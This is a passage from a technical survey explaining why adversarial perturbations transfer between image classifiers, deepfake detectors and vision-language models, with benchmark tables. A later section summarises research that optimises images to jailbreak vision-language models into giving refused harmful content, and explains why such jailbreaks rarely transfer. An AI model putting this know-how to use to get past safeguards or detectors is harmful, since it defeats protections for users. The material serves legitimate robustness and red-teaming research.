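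*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, in some settings, gradient training leads to a vulnerable two-layer network even though a robust one exists, because it tends to maximise the margin between classes. This theory doesn't depend on leftover weights either.

### Noisy images and convolutional filters

Real images vary at least a little in every direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so each has on average about 1/250 as much variance as one of the 216. Training changes the weights slowly in these low-variance directions, and what the network learns from them may be due to chance patterns in the training set.

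*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example of such an accident. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images, added slight pixel noise and reversed 10% of the labels. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to these images. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 1% of the distance between grey and white could reverse almost all its test predictions. It had used the noise to memorise the wrong labels. A second network trained on different noisy images would memorise different noise, so this kind of vulnerability should transfer poorly for a reason unrelated to initialisation.

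In a convolutional network, a first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions. Training therefore affects every first-layer weight, even if whole images occupy only a thin subset of pixel space. The network responds to an off-manifold change with filters that it learned on the manifold and applies at every position.

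Shared structure also makes the gradients of two such networks less random relative to each other. If the networks have the same filter sizes and reduce the image's resolution at the same points, their gradients may be concentrated in the same kinds of pattern. If this confined both gradients to the same 100 effective dimensions, the typical cosine would rise from 0.018 to 0.1, even if their directions were otherwise random. It would rise further if the gradients also tended to have the same sign along the same patterns. Perturbations should therefore transfer more readily between two convolutional networks than from a convolutional network to a vision transformer. This prediction is an extrapolation from the simple model, since Melamed and colleagues leave both convolutional networks and curved manifolds as open problems.

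### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers a different explanation. It argues that images contain patterns, called non-robust features, that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these features, but training for accuracy encourages classifiers to use them, and two classifiers that use the same ones will err on the same perturbations.

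In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, perturbed each training image so that the classifier moved it to the next class in the list, and relabeled the image as that class. Nearly every new label looks wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on only these relabeled images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. According to Nakkiran's account, its accuracy was 43.7% with an l2 perturbation budget of 0.5, whereas guessing would give 10%.

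A network that had learned from the visible content would have put every test image in the next class and scored close to zero, so the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify clean images. In a variant with randomly chosen labels, the visible content no longer misleads the network, and faint traces of ordinary features in the perturbations could help too. Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such traces in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

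Ilyas and colleagues also found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were most easily fooled by perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. They take this as evidence that shared non-robust features cause transfer. The correlation fits that explanation, but architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 in other respects might also learn more from the relabelled images and be more easily fooled.

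Non-robust features can't be perfectly off-manifold. If a direction is exactly perpendicular to a flat manifold, every clean image has the same value along it, so the direction can't help tell the classes apart. A useful feature must vary at least slightly along the manifold. But Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, which tends to discard faint texture, so they may have counted some predictive patterns as off-manifold.

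### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without such features. He trained ten extra ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, and changed the PGD step so that the perturbation moved the original classifier f towards a target class while the other ten kept to the correct one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^t,y_{\text{target}})+\tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_i\nabla_x L(f_i,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

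(For an l-infinity budget, PGD uses the sign of this combined gradient.) He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. These are the results for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target class on the original classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target class on a new classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
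| After training on relabelled images: agreement with true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled images: agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and say they never claimed that every adversarial perturbation contains useful features. They add that the result strengthens their argument about transfer, since a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer.

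Nakkiran illustrates the idea with a gradient that has an on-manifold "feature" part and an off-manifold "random" part, and describes his attack as an attempt to step only off the manifold. But the algorithm contains no model of the manifold. It removes whatever would fool ten other ResNet-18s, whether that is on or off the manifold. The experiment shows that perturbations specific to one network are easy to find, but not that they are more off-manifold than ordinary adversarial perturbations.

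Leftover initialisation alone does not easily explain the results for ordinary PGD. Each ResNet-18 had its own random initialisation, yet about half the perturbations produced the same target class on a new network. The small on-manifold part of each perturbation could in principle be responsible, but on CIFAR-10 Shamir and colleagues found that this part accounted for only 4% of an attack's effect on the classifier it was computed for. Either the on-manifold part matters much more for transfer than for the original attack, or some of the part that their autoencoder labelled off-manifold also transfers.

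Shamir and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment that doesn't involve non-robust features. Ordinary attacks move cats slightly to one side of the manifold and guacamoles to the other. A new network trained on the moved images with their new labels fits a decision boundary around them that is close to the original one. Unmoved cats therefore fall on the cat side again.

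Nakkiran's result is a problem for this reading because his perturbations also move images across the original classifier's boundary, and the geometry doesn't explain why training on them fails to recover that boundary. Shamir and colleagues also expect the boundaries of different architectures to lie close to the manifold. That would explain why a small perturbation can fool each of them, but not why the same perturbation would fool them all.

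### A theory in which off-manifold perturbations transfer

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion from the initialisation argument. In their manifold attack model, a two-class classifier is a product,

$$f(x)=f_b(x)\,\varphi(x).$$

The factor f_b is positive near the regions of the manifold that the classifier has learned to put in one class and negative near those it puts in the other. The factor φ depends only on the distance from x to the manifold M:

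$$\varphi(x)=\frac{r-\mathrm{dist}(x,M)}{r+\mathrm{dist}(x,M)}.$$

φ is 1 on the manifold and falls to zero at distance r. Beyond r it is negative, which reverses the predicted class. If r is smaller than the attacker's budget, a perturbation that moves the image farther than r from the manifold causes an error.

Chen and Liu prove that if the surrogate and the target have the same φ, every adversarial perturbation of the surrogate transfers, for any image in the regions the surrogate has learned. This holds even if the surrogate has learned some labels wrongly. They offer this result as an explanation of earlier experiments in which inaccurate surrogates produced transferable attacks.

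The curvature of the manifold limits how many images an attacker can perturb to fool a model. Where the manifold folds back close to itself, moving an image away from one fold can bring it nearer to another before it reaches distance r from the manifold. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an off-manifold perturbation if r is smaller than a constant that depends on the manifold's shape. They suggest that transfer attacks have limited success partly because some images have no such perturbation.

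The theorem assumes that independently trained networks behave alike off the manifold, which is what an explanation of transfer has to establish. Chen and Liu prove that with a different choice of φ, the surrogate's perturbations don't transfer for many images. For ReLU networks that approximate these classifiers, they prove only the weaker result that the perturbation limits the target's confidence in its original answer.

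A more serious difficulty is that random noise does less harm than an attack that moves an image equally far from the manifold, as the noise test in the PixelDefend experiments showed. φ can't explain this difference because it depends only on distance. For a perturbation to transfer, its direction must therefore also be harmful to both models.

### Interference between overlapping features

Recent work offers a possible explanation. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it. This interference is small on natural images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly change many features together so that the interference adds up.

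Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that a small artificial network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In a ResNet-18, they found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. But they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

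The link to transfer comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built a task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear encoder W_e compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the network then reads off a score for each class c along a direction w_c. The most efficient perturbation for turning class s into class t is proportional to

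$$W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

PGD found perturbations close to this one, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied how the inputs were correlated and measured transfer between networks that differed only in their random seed. The share of attacks that transferred was 5% with independent inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs, and 98% with correlations across all classes. The network places features that often occur together in directions that interfere little, so strong correlations leave only one possible arrangement, apart from rotations. Rotating the features preserves the angles between them, so the best perturbation of the input stays the same.

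These results also bear on the non-robust-feature account. Every input value was useful evidence in all three conditions, and the networks classified more than 95% of inputs correctly, so they presumably used much the same evidence. Yet transfer ranged from 5% to 98%. At least in this task, sharing useful features is not enough for transfer, because the networks must also arrange them similarly.

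The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack changed the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. The overlaps were similar across random seeds, as the account requires, but the transfer rates above come from the artificial task.

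Stevinson and colleagues expect such perturbations to be off-manifold, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations an attack exploits. If they are right, a perturbation can be off-manifold and still transfer well. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Swapping the initialisation and the data

An experiment that varies the initialisation and the training data separately could distinguish these accounts. It needs a dataset with a known manifold, such as the generated letters of Stutz and colleagues, so that the researcher can restrict an attack to directions perpendicular to the manifold. One pair of networks would have the same training images and independent initialisations, and another pair would have the same initialisation and separate samples of images.

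In the simple two-layer model, the second pair should have similar perpendicular gradients. Even if each network had half its neurons active on an image and the two halves were unrelated, the cosine would be about 0.5, against 0.018 for independent initialisations. The accounts give different predictions for perturbations restricted to perpendicular directions:

| Account | Same images, independent initialisations | Same initialisation, separate images | Random noise of equal length |
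|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover initialisation | Rarely transfer | Often transfer | Mostly harmless |
| Shared predictive features | No reason to transfer | No reason to transfer | Mostly harmless |
| Manifold attack model with a shared φ | Transfer | Transfer | As harmful as an attack |
| Feature interference | Transfer if the data fix the arrangement | Transfer if the data fix the arrangement | Mostly harmless |

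Varying weight decay is another test. Heavier weight decay should weaken perturbations that rely on leftover weights, whereas Stevinson and colleagues found that it made attacks on a vision transformer follow the overlaps between classes more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79 as the network's effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6. If perpendicular perturbations did transfer between independently initialised networks, the researcher could also generate letters whose slant, size and position are more strongly correlated. Under the interference account, this should increase transfer.

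## Between which models do pixel perturbations transfer?

Perturbations from an ordinary attack on one convolutional network rarely fool a vision transformer. More elaborate attacks on the same network, with the same limit on perturbation size, fool the transformer most of the time. Transfer also depends on how both models were trained and on the attacker's goal. Making a second model give any wrong label is much easier than making it give a chosen label or a chosen kind of text.

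### From one convolutional network to seven other classifiers

Wang and colleagues compared dozens of published attacks under the same conditions. They computed each perturbation in the table below on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested it on three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 attacked images that the model misclassified.

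| Model | FGSM (one step) | I-FGSM (plain iterative) | MI-FGSM (momentum) | MEF (flat maxima) | L2T (transformed inputs) | OPS (transformed inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
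| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 96.3 |

FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and I-FGSM is essentially PGD started from the clean image. Averaged over the seven targets, I-FGSM succeeded on 20% of images and OPS on 96%. So poor transfer is a property of plain I-FGSM, not of pixel perturbations in general, at least at this budget. We can't infer from these results how OPS would do at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. Wang and colleagues measured only success rates, so we also can't infer how much of each perturbation is off-manifold.

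The low figures may even overstate the plain attack, since some of the 7.5% for ViT may be images that ViT gets wrong anyway.

The single-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 only half as often as I-FGSM did, but it fooled all seven other models more often. I-FGSM may be overfitting, since its ten steps let it adapt the perturbation to details of the ResNet-50 that other networks don't share, much as a model can memorise details of its training set. The size of the perturbation may also matter, because a single step changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255, while ten steps that change direction can end closer to the original image.

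### What averaging removes

The stronger attacks all replace the gradient of one model at one image with some kind of average. Momentum keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps and moves in the direction of that total, so a direction that raises the loss at only one step has little influence. Input transformations resize, shift, rotate, mask or mix the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the picture. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. In general form, an attacker who uses transformations T and surrogates f₁ to f_K solves

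$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(f_k(T(x+\delta)),\,y)\big].$$

MEF averages over small changes to the attacked image instead. It looks for a perturbation in a flat region, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little more. Wang and colleagues report that perturbations in such regions tend to transfer better.

A simple model shows why averaging could help. Suppose the gradient of each model has length one and is the sum of a part that all models share, with squared length c, and a private part perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between the gradients of two models is then c. If an attacker averages the gradients of K surrogates, the private parts partly cancel, and the cosine between the average and the gradient of an unseen model becomes

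$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/K}}.$$

With c = 0.1, this cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four, and at most 0.32 however many the attacker adds. If the responses of different networks had nothing in common (c = 0), as in the simplest initialisation account, the cosine would stay at zero and averaging would produce no transfer. Since these attacks do transfer, networks with different architectures must share some of their sensitivity to pixel changes.

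The ensemble results are consistent with this. When the attacker used momentum and four convolutional surrogates instead of one, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. (The other three convolutional networks in the table were among the surrogates, so success on them doesn't count as transfer.) Yet OPS did far better with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. A single convolutional network evidently contains enough information to fool a transformer, but that information is hard to extract.

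Many of the strongest transfer attacks need a lot of computation because they compute gradients on many altered copies of the image at every step. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, which suggests that the original papers had compared them with weak competitors.

### Is the architecture responsible?

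The plain attack transferred somewhat better to convolutional networks than to transformers, as expected from the argument about shared filters, but this may be because some targets are easier to fool. Wang and colleagues also tested ten attacks on a ViT surrogate, and all ten fooled VGG-16 more often than PiT, even though PiT is a transformer like ViT and VGG-16 is a convolutional network. One attack, TGR, had success rates of 80.3% on VGG-16 and 61.3% on PiT. Isolating the effect of architecture requires comparing different surrogates against the same target.

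*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) makes such a comparison and also varies the training. It uses four small surrogates (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer) and eight larger targets (seven convolutional networks and a vision transformer), each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The attack averages gradients over copies of the image at 20 brightness levels and uses momentum, which makes it stronger than the plain attack. The budget is again 16/255, and the test set has 2,000 ImageNet images.

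Awad and colleagues report the target model's accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. The averages below come from their results for individual pairs.

| Surrogate → target | Normal → normal | Adversarial → normal | Normal → adversarial | Adversarial → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
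| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

For a given target, a surrogate from the same family is usually more effective. Convolutional surrogates were more effective than the transformer against convolutional targets in all four columns, and the transformer was more effective against the transformer target in three. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because it contains only one surrogate and one target. Awad and colleagues also report two different values for its last cell, 11.95% in their text and 6.90% in their detailed results.

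Transfer can depend on specific design similarities, not only on whether two models belong to the same family. A larger DenseNet had 8.45% accuracy on images perturbed to fool a normally trained DenseNet-121, while the vision transformer had 53.05%. MobileNetV3 had only 5.35% accuracy on images perturbed to fool EfficientNet-B0, but 21.30% on those perturbed to fool an older MobileNet. Awad and colleagues attribute this to MobileNetV3's design, which borrows elements from EfficientNet.

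### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad and colleagues stress that adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate. Averaged over all pairs, normally trained targets had 32.9% accuracy under attacks from normally trained surrogates and 26.6% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. The difference was much larger for adversarially trained targets, which had 48.1% accuracy with normally trained surrogates and 13.2% with adversarially trained ones.

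They conclude that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another. That conclusion depends on how one accounts for clean accuracy, which averaged 78.3% for the normally trained targets and 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy by about 51 percentage points on both kinds of target. As a share of clean accuracy, though, adversarially trained targets lost about 80% and normally trained ones 66%. By either measure, normally trained surrogates had little effect on adversarially trained targets, which lost only 16 points.

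Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against perturbations of up to 2/255 and tested transfer at 16/255. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 reduced all of these models to below 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 they had almost no protection against an attacker with full access. Yet they still classified about half the images correctly when the 16/255 perturbations came from normally trained networks. Those perturbations evidently relied on patterns that the adversarially trained models mostly don't use.

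To explain the transfer, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced each model's prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the normally trained version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that an attack on the adversarially trained model must disturb the visible object, which other models also use. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few example images. If they are right, adversarially trained surrogates may also produce perturbations with a larger on-manifold part, which they did not measure.

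Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes one adversarially trained target. The plain attack has a 39.7% success rate against it, far higher than against ViT. Most of that 39.7% is probably ordinary error, because most of Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained models misclassify 30 to 40% of unattacked ImageNet images. OPS reaches 60.9%, which is clearly more than ordinary error would explain.

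### Sixty deepfake detectors

Classifiers can also resemble each other because they learned from the same data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces to separate the effect of training data from that of architecture. They combined six backbones (the detectors' underlying network designs), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. Three of the backbones were convolutional and three were transformers.

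Mamede and colleagues tried to make manipulated faces pass as authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images and tested them on the other 59 detectors. They counted only images that the target detector had correctly flagged before the attack. They used a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes, and CW-EOT, which averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise.

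Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images on average when surrogate and target were the same detector. On other detectors, the average was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. To find out which similarities mattered, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with pairs that didn't, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared each property.

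| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Sharing a broad family mattered much less than sharing the exact backbone. AutoAttack depended most on the backbone, whereas shared pretraining and shared training images mattered more for CW-EOT. This may be because averaging removes the parts of a perturbation that are specific to the backbone and leaves those that reflect the data. But CW-EOT also pushes the image some distance past the detector's decision threshold, so averaging may not be the only reason for the difference.

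Shared starting weights can't be the only reason that networks with the same pretraining share off-manifold responses. Two detectors with the same backbone and pretraining start from the same weights, but 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining involve different backbones, which can't share weights. If shared pretraining had raised the success rate by 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons and had no effect in the 750, the average increase would have been 13.8 points, less than the 21.3 observed for CW-EOT. Much of the effect must therefore come from what the networks learned in pretraining.

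Average success rates can understate how vulnerable a target is to an attacker who tries many perturbations. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. The average success rate then rose to 64.5%, even though they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or had seen all of its manipulated training images. This is an upper bound, because the attack had 60 or 80 chances per image, and a real attacker would need some feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use.

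These detectors were good at recognising the type of manipulation they were trained on, but did much worse on mixed manipulations and on faces from another dataset, so some of the measured effects could change with better detectors. Mamede and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

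A deepfake detector has only two possible outputs, so any error is the one the attacker wants. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, so the difference between an untargeted and a targeted attack is large. If a perturbation made the second model put every image in an essentially random wrong class, its untargeted success rate would be 100% and its targeted rate about 0.1%.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the same methods gave very different rates for the two goals when perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 were tested on ViT.

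| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| STM | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| BSR | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| L2T | 63.2% | 41.5% |

OPS was by far the best untargeted attack, but L2T was three times as successful as OPS at producing a chosen label. Even on the ResNet-50 itself, OPS produced the chosen label on only 84.4% of images, so poor transfer doesn't explain all of its shortfall. All five methods originated as untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack, a method designed for targeted attacks, as the state of the art, though by their own figures it reached only 23.0% on ViT.

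So two models can share directions that destroy evidence for the correct class without sharing directions that create evidence for a particular other class. L2T shows that models can share some directions of the second kind too, even when one is a convolutional network and the other is a transformer.

### Images that make a language model comply

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A small network called a projector, or adapter, converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words.

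A more ambitious goal for an attacker is to jailbreak a vision-language model, which means getting it to provide harmful content that it would normally refuse to provide. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 openly available models. They optimised a single image to make harmful answers likely for a set of requests, then showed it to other models along with requests that had not been used in the optimisation. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

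The images always worked on the models they were optimised for, usually within 500 steps, and almost never on any others. They transferred no better between models that shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimising an image on eight models at once took no longer than optimising it on one. The image worked on all eight but failed on every other model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer might be easier. They took four models with the same components and the same starting weights, three of which had additional training data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. They also optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once. After the same model had gone through the data three times, the image raised its score only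 from about 30% to 40%.

Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images optimised on a model trained jointly from the start did not transfer at all to an otherwise identical model whose projector was first trained alone. Images optimised on an ensemble of eight closely related models worked almost perfectly on most related targets, but they also failed on the model with the separately trained projector. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the connection between vision and language plays a critical role.

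They also suggest that the attacker may have too much freedom. There are around 10 to the power of two million possible 512 by 512 images, compared with at most about 10 to the power of 100 possible text jailbreaks of a typical 20-token length. With so many images to choose from, the optimiser can easily find one that works on one model and no other. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a 224 by 224 input to an ordinary classifier has more than 10 to the power of 200,000 possible perturbations at a budget of 16/255, and the better attacks still transfer.

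### How to score a jailbreak

Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that did transfer between vision-language models. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to scoring. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a refusal from a fixed list as a success, so even nonsense could count. They also didn't report how often the models complied without the adversarial image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models the request from the published example of transfer, but with no image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

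The studies therefore differ in more than their models:

| Study | Attacker's goal | Allowed change | What counts as success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, OPS on ViT | Any wrong label | 16/255 | An error on any attacked image | 90.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, OPS on ViT | A chosen label | 16/255 | The target gives that label | 13.0% |
| Mamede and colleagues, CW-EOT | A manipulated face passes as authentic | 8/255 | An error on an image the target had detected | 19.5% on average |
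| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful, useful answers to many requests | Any value for any pixel | A higher score from Claude 3 Opus | Little or none, except between near-identical models |

Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find image jailbreaks that transfer, even though they gave the attacker the most freedom to change the image, so a tight limit on the perturbation doesn't explain the failure. Their goal was also the most demanding. An attack on a classifier only has to raise one wrong score above the correct one, while a jailbreak has to steer a long answer across many different requests. Some of their images started as random noise, so these experiments don't test small perturbations of natural pictures.

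### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar functions from input to output. It argues that attacks on a model's internal representation of the input usually don't transfer, because each model arranges its representations differently.

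They illustrate this with a network that computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H numbers representing the input and w holds the output weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input does equal damage to both. If an attacker adds δ to the internal representation instead, the output changes by

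$$w\cdot\delta \quad\text{in the first network and}\quad w\cdot(Q\delta)\quad\text{in the second.}$$

If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of a given length on the first network, the damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, which is 1.6% for H = 4,096. The argument is the same as for the randomly initialised weights in the two-layer network, but applied to directions inside the model instead of in pixel space.

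The example explains why internal attacks fail, but it assumes that input perturbations transfer. Two networks that give the same output for every possible image, including images far off the manifold, will be fooled by the same perturbations. Real networks agree on most natural images, but whether they also agree on perturbed ones is an open question.

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Input perturbations that caused a chosen wrong label worked nearly as well on new networks as on the original ones, while perturbations of the inner layers worked on the original networks but rarely on others. The input perturbations were large, since the smallest budget in this experiment was 0.25, about eight times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

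Gupta and colleagues explain the result for vision-language models by arguing that an image acts like an internal perturbation. The language model is trained mainly on text, and it receives the image only as vectors from a projector that differs from model to model. As evidence, they optimised a string of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. This test used no images, so it shows that text attacks can transfer between these models but doesn't show whether pixel changes can.

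Two other experiments support this more directly. Gupta and colleagues found that, after the projector, no two of the vision-language models they compared represented the same pictures in similar ways. When they bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack did transfer. In a related test on text-only models, internal attacks transferred between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose representations had cosine similarities above 0.9, but mostly failed between independently developed models, whose similarities were below 0.05.

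This explanation applies only to models with a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues note that another group also failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. They suggest that those models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this.

### Making a model misread a picture

An attacker can also try to make a vision-language model misidentify what an image shows, rather than break its rules. Transfer appears to be easier for these attacks. In their review of earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues list several that transferred successfully, making models misclassify images or produce a chosen description. One is by Dong and colleagues (2023), from a paper on Google's Bard, a closed commercial model. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu and colleagues,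 2025) reports that perturbations computed on open models caused GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to misinterpret images in ways the attacker had chosen.

One exception to this pattern, also listed by Schaeffer and colleagues, is an attack by Luo and colleagues that was designed to produce a chosen output but did not transfer between models. Transfer therefore depends on more than the attack's goal, and these papers also differ in their surrogates and success criteria.

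Still, the projector could plausibly explain the difference. Every projector learns to pass on what the encoder has recognised, so that the language model can describe it. If a perturbation makes several encoders produce the features of a teapot, their projectors should all convey "teapot", though with different vectors. Projectors don't learn to convey an instruction to ignore safety training, so an image that has this effect probably relies on peculiarities of one projector, and another projector would turn the same features into something else.

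A direct test would optimise one set of images to change the description of the picture and another to elicit harmful text, using the same surrogates, pixel budget and targets for both. If the explanation is right, replacing only the projector should leave most of the false descriptions intact and stop most of the jailbreaks.

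## How does a generative model remove a perturbation?

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs a plausible picture from the noisy version. For perturbations of the usual size, the reconstruction is further from the clean image than the attacked image was. Purification still helps because purifying the attacked and clean images with the same noise brings them much closer to each other.

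### Searching for a nearby clean image

Early purifiers tried to project the image onto the manifold more or less literally. MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, passes the input through an autoencoder trained on clean images, in the hope that the decoder can reproduce only what clean images contain. PixelDefend uses the PixelCNN with which Song and colleagues measured likelihoods. It works through the image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), searches the latent codes z of a generator G for

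$$z^*=\arg\min_z \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2$$

by gradient descent from several random starting points, and the classifier then sees G(z*) instead of x.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe one such method in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*. They search the codes of a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can generate an image in one step. The search favours codes whose images match the input in pixel values and local structure, and penalises codes that depart from the Gaussian distribution that codes are normally drawn from. The classifier then labels the images from several codes, and a vote over these labels gives the final prediction.

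A generator flexible enough to reproduce every clean image may also reproduce the perturbation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared four generative reconstruction methods on photographs of faces, using a classifier that detects eyeglasses and an adaptive attack with a budget of 16/255. A deep variational autoencoder had the highest clean accuracy, 99.43%, but a robust accuracy of zero. A method that predicts the latent code with an encoder, without further search, had the lowest clean accuracy, 93.95%, and the highest robust accuracy, 75.00%.

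### DiffPure step by step

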